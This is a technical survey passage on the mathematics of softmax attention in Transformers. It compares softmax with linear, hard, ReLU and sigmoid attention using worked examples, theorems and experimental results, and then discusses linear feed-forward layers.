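Bohbot and colleagues tested convergence on real text with BERT and BigBird, a Transformer for long documents, and found that it was slower than $1/\sqrt L$. They also fine-tuned a BigBird model to classify scientific papers and then let each query attend to a random sample of the keys. A quarter of the keys recovered most of the accuracy, and doubling that sample added little. Queries and keys with a larger attention horizon needed bigger samples. These experiments suggest that attention over text approaches a stable limit, but they don't show that the limit is linear, because the sampled keys still go through softmax, which can select among them.

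Mongaras and Larson tested linearity more directly in language models, where every linear variant had a clearly higher loss than softmax. Most of these variants were forms of kernelised attention, so the experiments do not exactly test the theorists' model. Still, they give no reason to expect the long-prompt result for Gaussian tokens to extend to text.

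## Tasks on which linear attention fails

To continue a text, a model often has to find one earlier word or fact and ignore the rest. Softmax attention can put nearly all its weight on one token, whereas the weights of linear self-attention grow only in proportion to the scores. Theorists have worked out how much this hurts performance on a few synthetic tasks, and language models without softmax show a similar weakness at retrieval.

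### Finding one relevant token

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task called single-location regression. Each prompt has $L$ random tokens, and the label depends on only one of them, whose position changes from prompt to prompt. Two hidden directions stay the same across prompts. Along the first, every token's coordinate has variance 1, with mean $\sqrt\nu$ for the relevant token and 0 for the others. Along the second, the relevant token's coordinate is the label. The signal strength $\nu$ determines how far the relevant token stands out along the first direction. At $\nu=10$, its mean is about three standard deviations above that of the others.

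The attention layer learns one direction for scores and one for values. If $\chi_\ell$ and $z_\ell$ are token $\ell$'s coordinates along them, the layer predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_{\ell=1}^L \sigma(\chi)_\ell\, z_\ell ,$$

where $\sigma$ is either softmax or the linear function $1+\chi_\ell$. The layer needs no separate query because every prompt poses the same question.

Softmax suits this task because of Bayes' rule. At a coordinate $\chi$, a Gaussian with mean $\sqrt\nu$ has $e^{\sqrt\nu\chi-\nu/2}$ times the density of one with mean 0. If $\chi_\ell$ is measured along the true first direction, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is therefore

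$$\frac{e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_j}} .$$

The best prediction weights each $z_\ell$ by this probability. A softmax head computes exactly this weighting once it has learned the two directions and the factor $\sqrt\nu$. Duranthon and colleagues prove that softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error with these weights.

Linear attention can also give the relevant token a larger weight on average, but the other $L-1$ tokens still add noise. With the best scaling of the scores and of the output, its error is

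$$1-\frac{L+\nu(L-1)}{L^2+\nu(L-1)} .$$

Leaving out the constant 1 gives the raw scores of linear self-attention, and the same calculation gives $L/(L+\nu)$. The errors for prompts of 10 tokens are as follows, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

| Signal strength $\nu$ | Linear, $1+\chi_\ell$ | Linear, raw scores | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
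| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | about $10^{-11}$ |

The difference grows with prompt length. On prompts of 1,000 tokens, linear attention needs a signal strength of about 1,000 to reach half the error that predicting zero would give, while softmax attention needs about 12.

In a variant of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest coordinate along the first direction. Softmax attention can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero by making its scores large. The error of linear attention is $1-(1+f^2)/L$, where $f$ is the expected maximum of $L$ standard normal numbers. This is 0.66 for 10 tokens, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000, so on long prompts linear attention is barely better than always predicting zero.

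Both formulas are for one layer with one head. They also assume that the learned score direction is uncorrelated with both the true and learned value directions, and that the learned value direction is uncorrelated with the true score direction. Random starts in high dimensions nearly satisfy these conditions, and gradient descent on the average loss preserves them. Duranthon and colleagues leave a full proof of convergence to future work because the loss has local minima elsewhere.

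With a limited number of training prompts, softmax attention is no longer optimal. Duranthon and colleagues calculated its test error with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. For three-token prompts, the error was still lower than that of linear attention in every setting they tried, and the results of training from random initialisations closely matched the predictions.

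### Prompts of different lengths

Softmax also has an advantage when prompts vary in length, even if nothing marks the relevant token ($\nu=0$). The best a layer can do then is average the tokens, which requires a weight of $1/L$ on each. Softmax attention adjusts this weight to the prompt length automatically, but the linear layer has to use the same weight for every length.

If prompts of one, two and three tokens are equally common, the best fixed weight is 0.5. The errors for the three lengths are then 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.50. Softmax attention has errors of 0, 0.50 and 0.67, which average 0.39.

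This gap would close if the linear layer of Duranthon and colleagues had a factor of $1/L$, which theorists often add by hand. The function $1+\chi_\ell$ would then also give an average and reach 0.39. The factor does not help a layer pick out one token among many, so the larger gap remains when there is a signal.

### What the exponential and the division each contribute

Duranthon and colleagues also tested two functions that each keep some of softmax's properties. The first gives each token the weight $1+\text{erf}(c+\chi_\ell)$, where $c$ is a learned offset. This weight is nonlinear and lies between 0 and 2, but it doesn't depend on the other tokens. The second applies softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\chi_\ell})$, to each token and divides by the sum over tokens, as softmax does.

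The erf and softplus versions both had errors between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying the prompt length hurt the erf version but not the softplus version, so softmax's advantage when prompt length varies comes from its normalisation. The softplus version fell further behind softmax as prompts got longer, because softplus grows only linearly for large scores. If one token has a score of 10 and 99 others have a score of 0, softmax gives the high-scoring token 99.6% of the weight, while normalised softplus gives it 13%.

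Mongaras and Larson found that in language models, the exponential matters more than the exact form of the division. Replacing the softmax denominator with a norm that rescales the attention output kept the loss close to that of ordinary softmax, including in runs with 2 billion parameters and runs with 4,096-token prompts. Dividing by the prompt length instead gave a similar loss but made training unstable. Replacing the exponential with a product of ReLU features of the query and key raised the loss substantially, whichever divisor they used.

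A theorist who normalises each head's output can drop the softmax denominator without changing the result. For each query, the denominator divides the head's whole output by a single positive number, and the norm cancels any such scaling. In the three-token worked example, the output is $(4.35,8.42)$ before the division and $(0.57,1.10)$ after it, and RMSNorm maps both to $(0.65,1.26)$. Dropping the denominator doesn't make the proof much easier, because the norm is itself a division. A model that drops both the denominator and the norm is closer to the unstable runs.

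For in-context linear regression, by contrast, He and colleagues could replace the exponential with several other functions without hurting performance much, because a good predictor doesn't have to single out a few tokens. An experiment on that task therefore can't show that the exponential is unimportant in general.

### Classifying a point by its neighbours

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) compare softmax and linear attention on in-context classification. For each prompt, they draw several class vectors at random on the unit sphere and label each example by its nearest class vector. The network must classify a new point $x_q$ from the labelled examples, without seeing the class vectors.

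Linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss here, starting from zero weights. At zero weights every class has the same probability, and this common term cancels in the final softmax over classes. With $n$ examples and step size $\eta$, the score of class $c$ is then

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} x_i^\top x_q .$$

This sum depends only on the total of the vectors in each class, so it loses their arrangement. For example, suppose two neighbouring classes on the unit circle each have 20 evenly spread examples. Class A covers −90° to 0°, and class B covers 0° to 20°. The average vector of class A has length 0.90 and points to −45°, while that of class B has length 0.995 and points to 10°. A query at −15° lies well inside class A, but its inner products with the two averages are 0.78 and 0.90, so linear attention assigns it to B. Adding one class A example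 at −15° would barely change these inner products.

Softmax attention can compare the query with its neighbours instead. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Their kernel is

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is close to 1 for points much nearer than the width $\sigma$ and close to 0 for distant ones. For vectors of length 1 it equals $e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2}$ times a constant, so the softmax numerator can compute it. In the example, a width of 0.1 (about 6 degrees) gives class A 98% of the weight.

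The softmax denominator makes the step size depend on the query:

$$\eta(x_q)\;\propto\;\frac{n}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}} .$$

The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. Softmax attention therefore has two quantities to tune, the width and the overall step size, while linear attention has only the step size.

With five classes, 100 examples and five dimensions, trained layers closely matched the corresponding algorithms. However, softmax layers sometimes learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels. The construction therefore describes only the more common outcome of training.

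To find out which feature mattered, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models on prompts of increasing length.

| Model | Kernel width | Step size depends on the query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | No | Worse than full softmax attention |
| Softmax attention, $\sigma^2=1$ | Fixed | Yes | Query-dependent step helps little |
| Kernel gradient descent | Tuned | No | Almost the accuracy of full softmax attention, but a higher loss |
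| Full softmax attention | Learned | Yes | High accuracy and a lower loss |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from adjusting the width. At $\sigma^2=1$, an example at the same point as the query gets only 3% more weight than one 15 degrees away, so the exponential barely favours neighbours. The query-dependent step mainly improves confidence. With a single step size, making correct predictions more confident also makes mistakes more confident, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

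The link to the kernel depends on all vectors having length 1, an assumption that Dragutinović and colleagues justify by the use of LayerNorm. If the lengths vary, the numerator contains an extra factor $e^{\lVert x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which favours long vectors whether or not they are near the query. The link can therefore fail in a relaxed model that keeps softmax but drops normalisation.

Linear attention fails at only some classification tasks. It can succeed when two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, because the best boundary is then linear and the gate that softmax adds on such mixtures is unnecessary.

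### Removing noise from clustered data

In the denoising task of Gabet and colleagues, no linear attention network can come close to the lowest error, however many heads or layers it has. Clean points come from two Gaussian clusters whose centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ are equally far from the origin. Each cluster has variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction, and each observation adds noise of variance $\xi^2$. Given an infinitely long prompt of noisy observations and one noisy query $z$, the network has to estimate the clean point behind the query. The best estimate is

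$$f^*(z)=(1-a)\,z+a\,\big(\beta_1(z)\,m_1+\beta_2(z)\,m_2\big),\qquad a=\frac{\xi^2}{\gamma^2+\xi^2},$$

where $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that the query belongs to cluster $k$. The estimate shrinks the observation and pulls it towards the centre of the more likely cluster.

A linear attention layer on an infinite prompt multiplies the query $z$ by a fixed matrix, $V\,\mathbb E[z'z'^\top]\,U$, where $z'$ is a prompt token. Adding heads adds such matrices and stacking layers multiplies them, so the output is still a matrix times $z$. But the probabilities $\beta_k(z)$ follow an S-shaped curve, which no matrix can reproduce.

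In a one-dimensional example, points come from two equally common clusters centred at 3 and −3, each with variance 0.1, and are observed with noise of variance 1. The best linear map multiplies the observation by 0.90 and has a mean squared error of 0.90, compared with about 0.14 for the best estimate. For an observation of 1.5, the linear map returns 1.35, while the best estimate is 2.86 because the point almost certainly came from the cluster at 3.

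Two softmax heads can reproduce $f^*$ exactly. One head is enough only if $\gamma^2=\xi^2$, because the same value matrix scales both the observation and the cluster centres. Gabet and colleagues also give a construction with residual connections in which the layer gets the centres from the prompt, so its weights work for any pair of centres as long as the two variances do not change.

The difference also affects conclusions about depth. Suppose the clusters are equally common and have no spread. If their centres are more than $2\xi$ apart, applying the best denoiser repeatedly sends almost every point to one of two stable positions, and if they are closer, it sends every point to the midpoint. Repeating a linear map can't produce two isolated stable positions, so a linear relaxed model would not show this transition.

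The theorem covers networks made only of linear attention. For a fixed pair of clusters, a nonlinear feed-forward layer could learn the S-shaped curve, so the result doesn't show that a Transformer with linear attention and ordinary feed-forward layers would fail.

### Retrieval in language models

In large models too, how much performance drops when softmax is replaced depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a LLaMA-style softmax model with three alternatives at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. TNL and cosFormer2 use forms of linear attention, and HGRN2 is a related recurrent network. Training used up to 300 billion tokens, and prompts were up to 8,192 tokens long. The results at 7 billion parameters were as follows.

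| Model | Commonsense reasoning | WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | Needle retrieval | Long-document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (softmax) | 56.7 | 15.2 | 59.7 | 14.6 |
| TNL | 58.6 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 30.8 | 13.5 |
| cosFormer2 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 23.6 | 15.2 |

In the needle test, a model must answer a question after reading a long text that contains both the question and its answer. The softmax model with 410 million parameters scored 52.3, well above all three alternatives with 7 billion. But cosFormer2 scored highest on the long-document tasks, which include summaries and question answering, so long inputs are not a problem in themselves. These comparisons used the same learning-rate schedule and batch size for every architecture, and tuning them separately for each one might change the smaller differences.

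Shen and colleagues attribute the weak retrieval to the fixed size of the memory. A softmax layer goes back over every earlier token for each new query, while the alternatives have to compress those tokens before the query arrives.

A rough calculation shows the size of this problem in plain linear self-attention. Suppose a head stores 8,192 values under random keys of length 1 with 128 coordinates, the head size in these models. A query equal to one key retrieves the right value plus all the others, each weighted by the inner product of its key with the query. These inner products have variance 1/128, so if the values are also random, the unwanted part is about $\sqrt{8191/128}=8$ times as large as the right value. A softmax head that multiplies the same inner products by 12 gives the right token about 92% of the weight. Keeping all the tokens in storage wouldn't help linear self-attention,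 because the interference comes from its weights.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested how many softmax layers a model needs by comparing models with different proportions of linear and softmax layers. Language-modelling performance changed little with the proportion. But recall on RULER, a set of long-context tests, was between about 0.1 and 0.35 for purely linear models and about 0.42 for a purely softmax one. With three linear layers for every softmax layer, most of the architectures came close to 0.42 or exceeded it.

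A few softmax layers can thus restore most of the lost retrieval ability. In the released hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied, the softmax layers perform the lookup, which suggests why. A relaxed model in which every layer is linear leaves out these softmax layers.

None of these experiments tests the linear self-attention that theorists analyse. The linear layers use kernelised attention, gates, decay or normalisation, often in combination, and the networks keep their nonlinear feed-forward layers. Such additions usually improve linear attention, so the plain version probably retrieves no better.

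The additions also matter for the favourable results. Shen and colleagues found that their alternatives matched or beat softmax on general language tasks, but Mongaras and Larson found a clearly higher loss than softmax for every linear variant they trained. The two studies differ in scale, data and architecture. Mongaras and Larson mostly used simple kernels, while even Shen and colleagues' cosFormer2, which has no decay, includes an output gate, special position encodings and a normalisation layer. The good perplexities in the table are therefore weak evidence that a relaxed model with raw-score attention would predict text well.

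### Where linear attention does better

In Boursier and Boyer's simulations of in-context linear regression with a limited number of examples, linear attention had a lower error than a single softmax head. With 40 examples in five dimensions and a noise variance of 0.1, the best linear layer has an error of 0.14 above the noise, while He and colleagues' approximation gives 0.27 for one softmax head. With 400 examples, the errors are 0.016 and 0.036.

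Softmax does worse here because it gives more weight to examples similar to the query, while under a linear rule dissimilar examples can be just as informative. Suppose the rule is $y=2x$, the query is 1, and the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Linear attention gives the second example a negative weight, which turns its label from $-2$ into 2, so the two average to the correct answer, 2. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, averaging halves that variance.

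A softmax head with scores of 1 and −1 gives the examples weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and its output is 1.52. Multiplying by 1.31 corrects the output to 2, but the prediction's noise variance is then $1.36\sigma^2$ instead of $0.5\sigma^2$, because it relies almost entirely on the first example. Subtracting a second head with opposite scores removes the extra variance by giving the second example the required negative weight.

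## Hard, ReLU and sigmoid attention as substitutes for softmax

Hard, ReLU and sigmoid attention, unlike linear self-attention, keep a nonlinearity that lets them pick out one token. Hard attention replaces the softmax weights with a selection rule, while ReLU and sigmoid attention compute each weight from a single score, with no shared denominator.

### Two kinds of hard attention

Hard attention gives weight only to tokens with the highest score. Unique hard attention breaks ties by picking either the leftmost or the rightmost tied token. Averaging hard attention divides the weight equally among the tied tokens. The table shows both variants for four tokens with scores 1, 3, 3 and −1 and values 0, 10, 20 and 8.

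| Attention | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Unique, rightmost | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 20 |
| Averaging | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 15 |
| Softmax | 0.063, 0.464, 0.464, 0.009 | 14.0 |

Lowering the temperature of softmax moves its weights towards those of averaging hard attention. When several positions tie for the highest score, the weights don't approach those of unique hard attention, because softmax gives equal scores equal weights.

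### What hard attention makes provable

Theorists mostly use hard attention to find out which formal languages (sets of strings) a Transformer can recognise. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. These are the languages that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise with a fixed depth and a size that grows polynomially with the length of the string.

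The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that the proof works because each position needs only about $\log L$ bits of information. A token starts with its symbol and its position. A unique-hard head adds the contents of one other token, so a one-head layer at most doubles the information. After a fixed number of layers the total is still of order $\log L$, and a circuit of polynomial size can tabulate any function of that many bits.

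Averaging attention removes this limit, because it can recognise majority, the language of strings with at least as many ones as zeros, which lies outside AC0. The head gives every token the same score and outputs the fraction of ones, which the network compares with one half. Softmax also gives equal weights to equal scores, so the same construction works with softmax. The AC0 limit on unique hard attention therefore does not apply to the full architecture.

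Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, proved that transformers with averaging hard attention and floating-point numbers recognise only languages in TC0. This class also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. If the model instead uses rational numbers of unlimited size, it can recognise every language.

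*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) argues that unique hard attention is more realistic than it looks. Some softmax networks compute parity, but trained Transformers fail to learn it, and unique hard attention cannot compute it either. The argument does not generalise, because unique hard attention also cannot compute majority, which Merrill and colleagues found Transformers can learn.

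AC0 is also only an upper bound. In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) found a language in AC0 that transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise. Without position embeddings, and with each token attending only to earlier tokens, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which regular expressions can describe with union, concatenation and complement but without unlimited repetition.

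Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unique Hard Attention* that this result depends on how the network breaks ties. When all earlier tokens tie, the rightmost rule selects the previous token and the leftmost rule selects the first. A network with only the leftmost rule is strictly weaker than one with the rightmost rule. By combining their result with a theorem by Li and Cotterell, Jerad and colleagues show that the leftmost network recognises exactly the same languages as a softmax network with fixed precision. Leftmost hard attention is therefore a faithful substitute for softmax at fixed precision, whereas rightmost hard attention can recognise languages that softmax cannot.

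### How closely softmax can imitate hard attention

The bound $2Le^{-\gamma/\tau}$ on the difference between soft and hard weights also holds for averaging hard attention, if $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest score and the next distinct one. Reducing the bound to 0.1 for 1,000 tokens requires multiplying the scores by $9.9/\gamma$ before applying softmax. This factor is about 10 for a gap of 1, about 9,900 for a gap of $1/L$ and about 10 billion for a gap of $1/L^3$.

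Published constructions do have such small gaps. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, cite one with a gap of $1/L$ and a family with gaps of order $1/L^3$. They prove that any averaging network can keep its parameters and switch to softmax, with an error as small as desired, if the multiplier is of order

$$\frac1\gamma\,\log\frac{L\,x_{\max}}{\gamma},$$

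where $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry of any input vector (or 1, if that is larger). The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Imitating unique hard attention also requires a way to break ties. If distinct scores differ by at least 1, adding $j/(2L)$ to the score of token $j$ breaks ties in favour of the rightmost token. Multiplying the new scores by $6L$ then brings the output within $4e^{-3}\approx0.20$ of the hard attention output when the values are between 0 and 1. If the output stands for true or false, a ReLU feed-forward layer can round it to exactly 0 or 1, which stops errors from building up across layers. A relaxed model with linear feed-forward layers cannot do this rounding.

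Hahn's theorem means that the multiplier has to grow with prompt length, unless the network avoids the theorem's limitation in another way, such as through normalisation with $\varepsilon=0$. For prompts up to a fixed maximum length, one large multiplier is enough. Yang and colleagues' *Transformer Cookbook* treats such constructions as legitimate if the author states how the parameters depend on the maximum length.

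Svete and colleagues proved that softmax can exactly simulate averaging hard attention when precision grows with $\log L$. In their theorem, the network and its temperature can differ for each length, as long as a simple algorithm can construct them. It is not known whether one set of parameters can do the same for all lengths.

Trained networks are less sharp than these constructions. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) show in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest scores among $L$ tokens differ by $\delta$, no token can receive a weight above $e^\delta/L$. When a fixed vocabulary and continuous layers keep $\delta$ bounded, every weight tends to zero as the prompt grows.

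They measured $\delta$ in the language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 across heads, and a head with that spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on one of 4,000 tokens. The largest spread was 14.8, which would allow near-hard attention until prompts reached millions of tokens. Hard attention may therefore describe some heads well and others badly at ordinary prompt lengths.

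In a separate experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head network to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Switching a trained network to hard attention does not fix this, because the wrong item often has the highest score in larger sets.

### ReLU attention

ReLU attention gives token $j$ the weight $\text{ReLU}(s_{ij})/L$. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Transformers as Statisticians* to build networks that run ridge regression, Lasso, logistic regression and other statistical methods on the examples in a prompt.

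ReLU suits this purpose because the gradient of a loss is a sum over examples. If $w$ is the current predictor and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, the gradient is

$$\frac1L\sum_j \ell'(w^\top x_j,\,y_j)\,x_j .$$

Suppose the query token stores $w$ and a constant 1, and each example token stores $x_j$, $y_j$ and a 1. The score can then be $a\,w^\top x_j+b\,y_j+c$ for any chosen numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $x_j$ as the value, each head contributes $x_j$ multiplied by the ReLU of this score. A sum of such ReLUs over several heads can approximate $\ell'$.

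For squared error, $\ell'$ is the residual $t=w^\top x_j-y_j$, which two heads can compute exactly as $\text{ReLU}(t)-\text{ReLU}(-t)$. The Huber loss limits the influence of outliers, because its $\ell'$ is the residual clipped to between −1 and 1. Three heads can compute this exactly as $\text{ReLU}(t+1)-\text{ReLU}(t-1)-\text{ReLU}(1)$.

Bai and colleagues show that $K+1$ layers can approximate $K$ steps of gradient descent for a broad class of smooth convex losses, with an error that grows only linearly in $K$. Their networks can also run ridge regression with several penalties and select one that does well on held-out examples.

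The identity for two heads also makes linear self-attention with a factor of $1/L$ an exact special case of ReLU attention with twice as many heads. Possibility results therefore carry over from linear to ReLU attention, but extending them to softmax requires another proof. Bai and colleagues call replacing softmax with ReLU a technical convenience and note that ReLU weights, like softmax weights, are non-negative and typically have a bounded sum. This resemblance makes transfer plausible but does not establish it. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) proves its impossibility results for ReLU attention and then again for softmax, though only for one layer with one head.

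Image models lose little accuracy when ReLU replaces softmax in attention. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, found that ReLU attention approached or matched softmax across small to large models when its output was divided by roughly $L$. Several other functions did about equally well. Using the raw scores with no function applied reduced accuracy, so some nonlinearity seems to matter even for classifying images. In *Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023), replacing softmax with a scaled ReLU lowered one model's accuracy from 80.5% to 80.0% and raised another's from 80.1% to 80.2%.

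These experiments provide little evidence about text or inputs of varying length. In speech recognition, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* that ReLU attention was unstable and did worse.

### Sigmoid attention

The main subject of that paper is sigmoid attention, which gives token $j$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ij}+b)}} .$$

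With $b=0$ and scores near zero, as at the start of training, each weight is about 0.5, so the weights over 4,096 tokens sum to about 2,048. Ramapuram and colleagues found that such large initial outputs hurt training, and recommend $b=-\log L$. Each weight then equals $e^{s_{ij}}/(e^{s_{ij}}+L)$, and the sum starts near 1.

They trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 1 billion parameters and 4,096-token inputs, sigmoid attention with the bias alone averaged 48.2 across English benchmarks, slightly below softmax at 49.2. After they added a normalisation to the attention output of both models, sigmoid attention scored 50.2 and softmax 49.4. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 59.6 and 59.0. The good results at this input length depend on extra normalisation, so they do not support a relaxed model that replaces softmax with a sigmoid and also drops normalisation.

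Sigmoid attention can also be more stable than softmax in training. In *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a 160-million-parameter model of single-cell data diverged with softmax after 40,000 to 60,000 steps, while the sigmoid version completed all 80,000. The test was deliberately harsh, with inputs of 8,192 tokens and no gradient clipping.

Sigmoid attention appeals to theorists because it is smooth and has no shared denominator. Ramapuram and colleagues bound how strongly its output can respond to a small change in the tokens. They say that if all token vectors have norm at most $R$, this sensitivity grows at most like $R^2$, whereas for softmax it can reach the order of $R^2e^{cR^2}$ for some constant $c$. The advantage is smaller than these rates suggest, because their bound also contains a factor that can be as large as the smaller of $e^{\mu}$ and $L$, where $\mu$ is the largest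 score and $L$ is the prompt length. Scores can themselves grow like $R^2$, so this factor can be exponential in $R^2$ when prompts are long.

### Selecting a token with each substitute

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, while ReLU and sigmoid weights change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 more than each of 99 others. The table gives the relevant token's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, for two sets of scores with this gap.

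| Attention | Scores 11 and 1 | Scores 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Sigmoid, $b=-\log L$ | 28% | 99% |
| ReLU | 10% | 100% |
| Linear | 10% | 1% |

ReLU and sigmoid attention can therefore select a token if the network has learned to give irrelevant tokens negative scores. This does not work for linear attention, because negative scores also contribute to its output.

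Longer prompts cause a separate problem because they dilute softmax weights. Veličković and colleagues suggest that unnormalised mechanisms such as sigmoid attention avoid this dilution, though they rank items less well. Sigmoid attention does avoid it with a fixed bias, but the total weight can then grow with the prompt. With $b=-\log L$, where $L$ is the prompt length, a token with score $s$ gets a weight of at most $e^{s}/L$, so the dilution returns. The factor $1/L$ in ReLU attention also shrinks the output as the prompt grows, even when all the weight is on the right token.

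The substitutes also give different outputs in the long-prompt limit. For standard normal tokens, scores equal to $u$ times the token and an identity value matrix, both softmax and linear attention tend to $u$. ReLU attention tends to $u/2$, because the tokens are symmetric about zero. Sigmoid attention with the recommended bias tends to $u\,e^{u^2/2}$, which is 14.8 at $u=2$. Rescaling the value matrix can correct ReLU's factor of 2 but not the sigmoid's factor, which varies with the query. The result that softmax becomes linear on long Gaussian prompts therefore does not extend to sigmoid attention.

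### Which substitute suits which claim

| Attention | Varying prompt length | Gradients | Closeness to trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Selects one token at any length | Zero for queries and keys, except where the selection changes | Cannot count, as trained models can |
| Averaging hard | Averages tied tokens at any length | As for unique | Can count and select, but often too sharp |
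| ReLU | Needs a factor of $1/L$ | Kink at zero | Close to softmax on images, unstable on speech |
| Sigmoid | Needs a bias of about $-\log L$ | Smooth | Matches softmax at 7 billion parameters with extra normalisation |
| Linear | Needs a factor of $1/L$ | Polynomial | Less accurate on images, weak at retrieval |

Averaging hard attention is usually the best choice for claims about which languages or discrete algorithms a Transformer can handle. A paper that uses it should state the score gap and the numerical precision, so that readers can work out how large the scores must be in a softmax version. Unique hard attention, with ties broken in favour of the leftmost position, suits fixed-precision networks without position embeddings.

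ReLU attention suits claims that a Transformer can carry out a statistical method, because the outputs of its heads can be summed to form the required functions. A claim about language models still requires converting the construction to softmax.

Hard attention is unsuitable for claims about training because its gradient with respect to the queries and keys is zero almost everywhere. Sigmoid attention is the most natural substitute when the task requires selection. With independent tokens and a fixed query, its average output is a sum of one average per token, although these averages seldom have a closed form. Linear attention is easier to use when the proof needs exact formulas and the task does not require selection. Softmax is safer for claims about how error changes with prompt length, because the other smooth options have a dependence on length that is set by hand.

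## Making feed-forward layers linear, alone and with other removals

Theorists who simplify attention often also replace the ReLU or GELU in the feed-forward layers with the identity. If the model also has no normalisation, these layers don't let it compute any new functions, although they still affect training. Language models perform much worse when all their feed-forward layers are linear, and training can fail when normalisation is also removed.

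### What disappears with the nonlinearity

Without ReLU, the two matrices of a feed-forward layer multiply into one:

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=Ax+b,\qquad A=W_2W_1,\quad b=W_2b_1+b_2.$$

The hidden width no longer matters as long as it is at least $d$. A typical layer has $4d$ hidden units and therefore $8d^2$ weights, but $A$ has only $d^2$ entries. For $d=768$, the layer uses 4.7 million weights to represent a matrix with 0.6 million entries.

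Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, describe ReLU as a choice between two weights. A hidden unit's outgoing weight is $w$ when its input is positive and 0 when it is not. With the identity, the weight is $w$ in both cases, so the input no longer chooses anything. In the worked example, whose hidden units compute the difference and the sum of the two coordinates, the layer without ReLU outputs $(-1.12,1.66)$ instead of $(0,1.66)$, and the same matrix applies to every input:

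$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without normalisation, this matrix can be folded into the neighbouring layers. The residual connection turns $x$ into $Tx+b$, where $T=I+A$. Since $T$ is invertible here, an attention-only network can carry $x$ in its residual stream and adjust its weights to compensate. In the next attention layer, $W_QT$ replaces $W_Q$, the key and value matrices change in the same way, and extra biases account for $b$. Multiplying $W_O$ by $T^{-1}$ on the left converts the layer's update to the old coordinates. The same procedure works block by block up to the output matrix. If $T$ were not invertible, a tiny change to $A$ would make it so, and the attention-only network could approximate the original as closely as desired on bounded inputs.

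A theorem about which functions linear self-attention can compute therefore already covers models that add linear feed-forward layers.

Normalisation prevents this folding. A pre-norm block computes $x+A\,\text{Norm}(x)$, which is not linear in $x$ because doubling $x$ leaves the second term unchanged. So in a paper that uses linear feed-forward layers but keeps normalisation, the block is still nonlinear.

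### Leaving the layer out

Omitting the feed-forward layer is the same as setting $A$ and $b$ to zero. Without normalisation, a model that omits the layer can represent the same functions as one with a linear layer, apart from the limiting case above, but the two models can train differently.

In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) design a transformer without feed-forward layers. They assume that the tokens lie near several orthogonal low-dimensional subspaces, and that each token has a signal in its own subspace and noise in the others. Each subspace has one attention head, which projects the tokens onto the subspace, compares them there, and adds a weighted combination of the projections to the residual stream. They prove that each layer improves the signal-to-noise ratio at a linear rate.

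The proof sets the query, key and value matrices to the subspaces themselves, so it shows what suitable weights can do, but not that training finds them. In experiments on images and text, Wang and colleagues report performance close to that of standard Transformers such as GPT-2. They add LayerNorm to improve performance, so these experiments don't test a model that lacks both normalisation and feed-forward layers.

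### Bilinear layers

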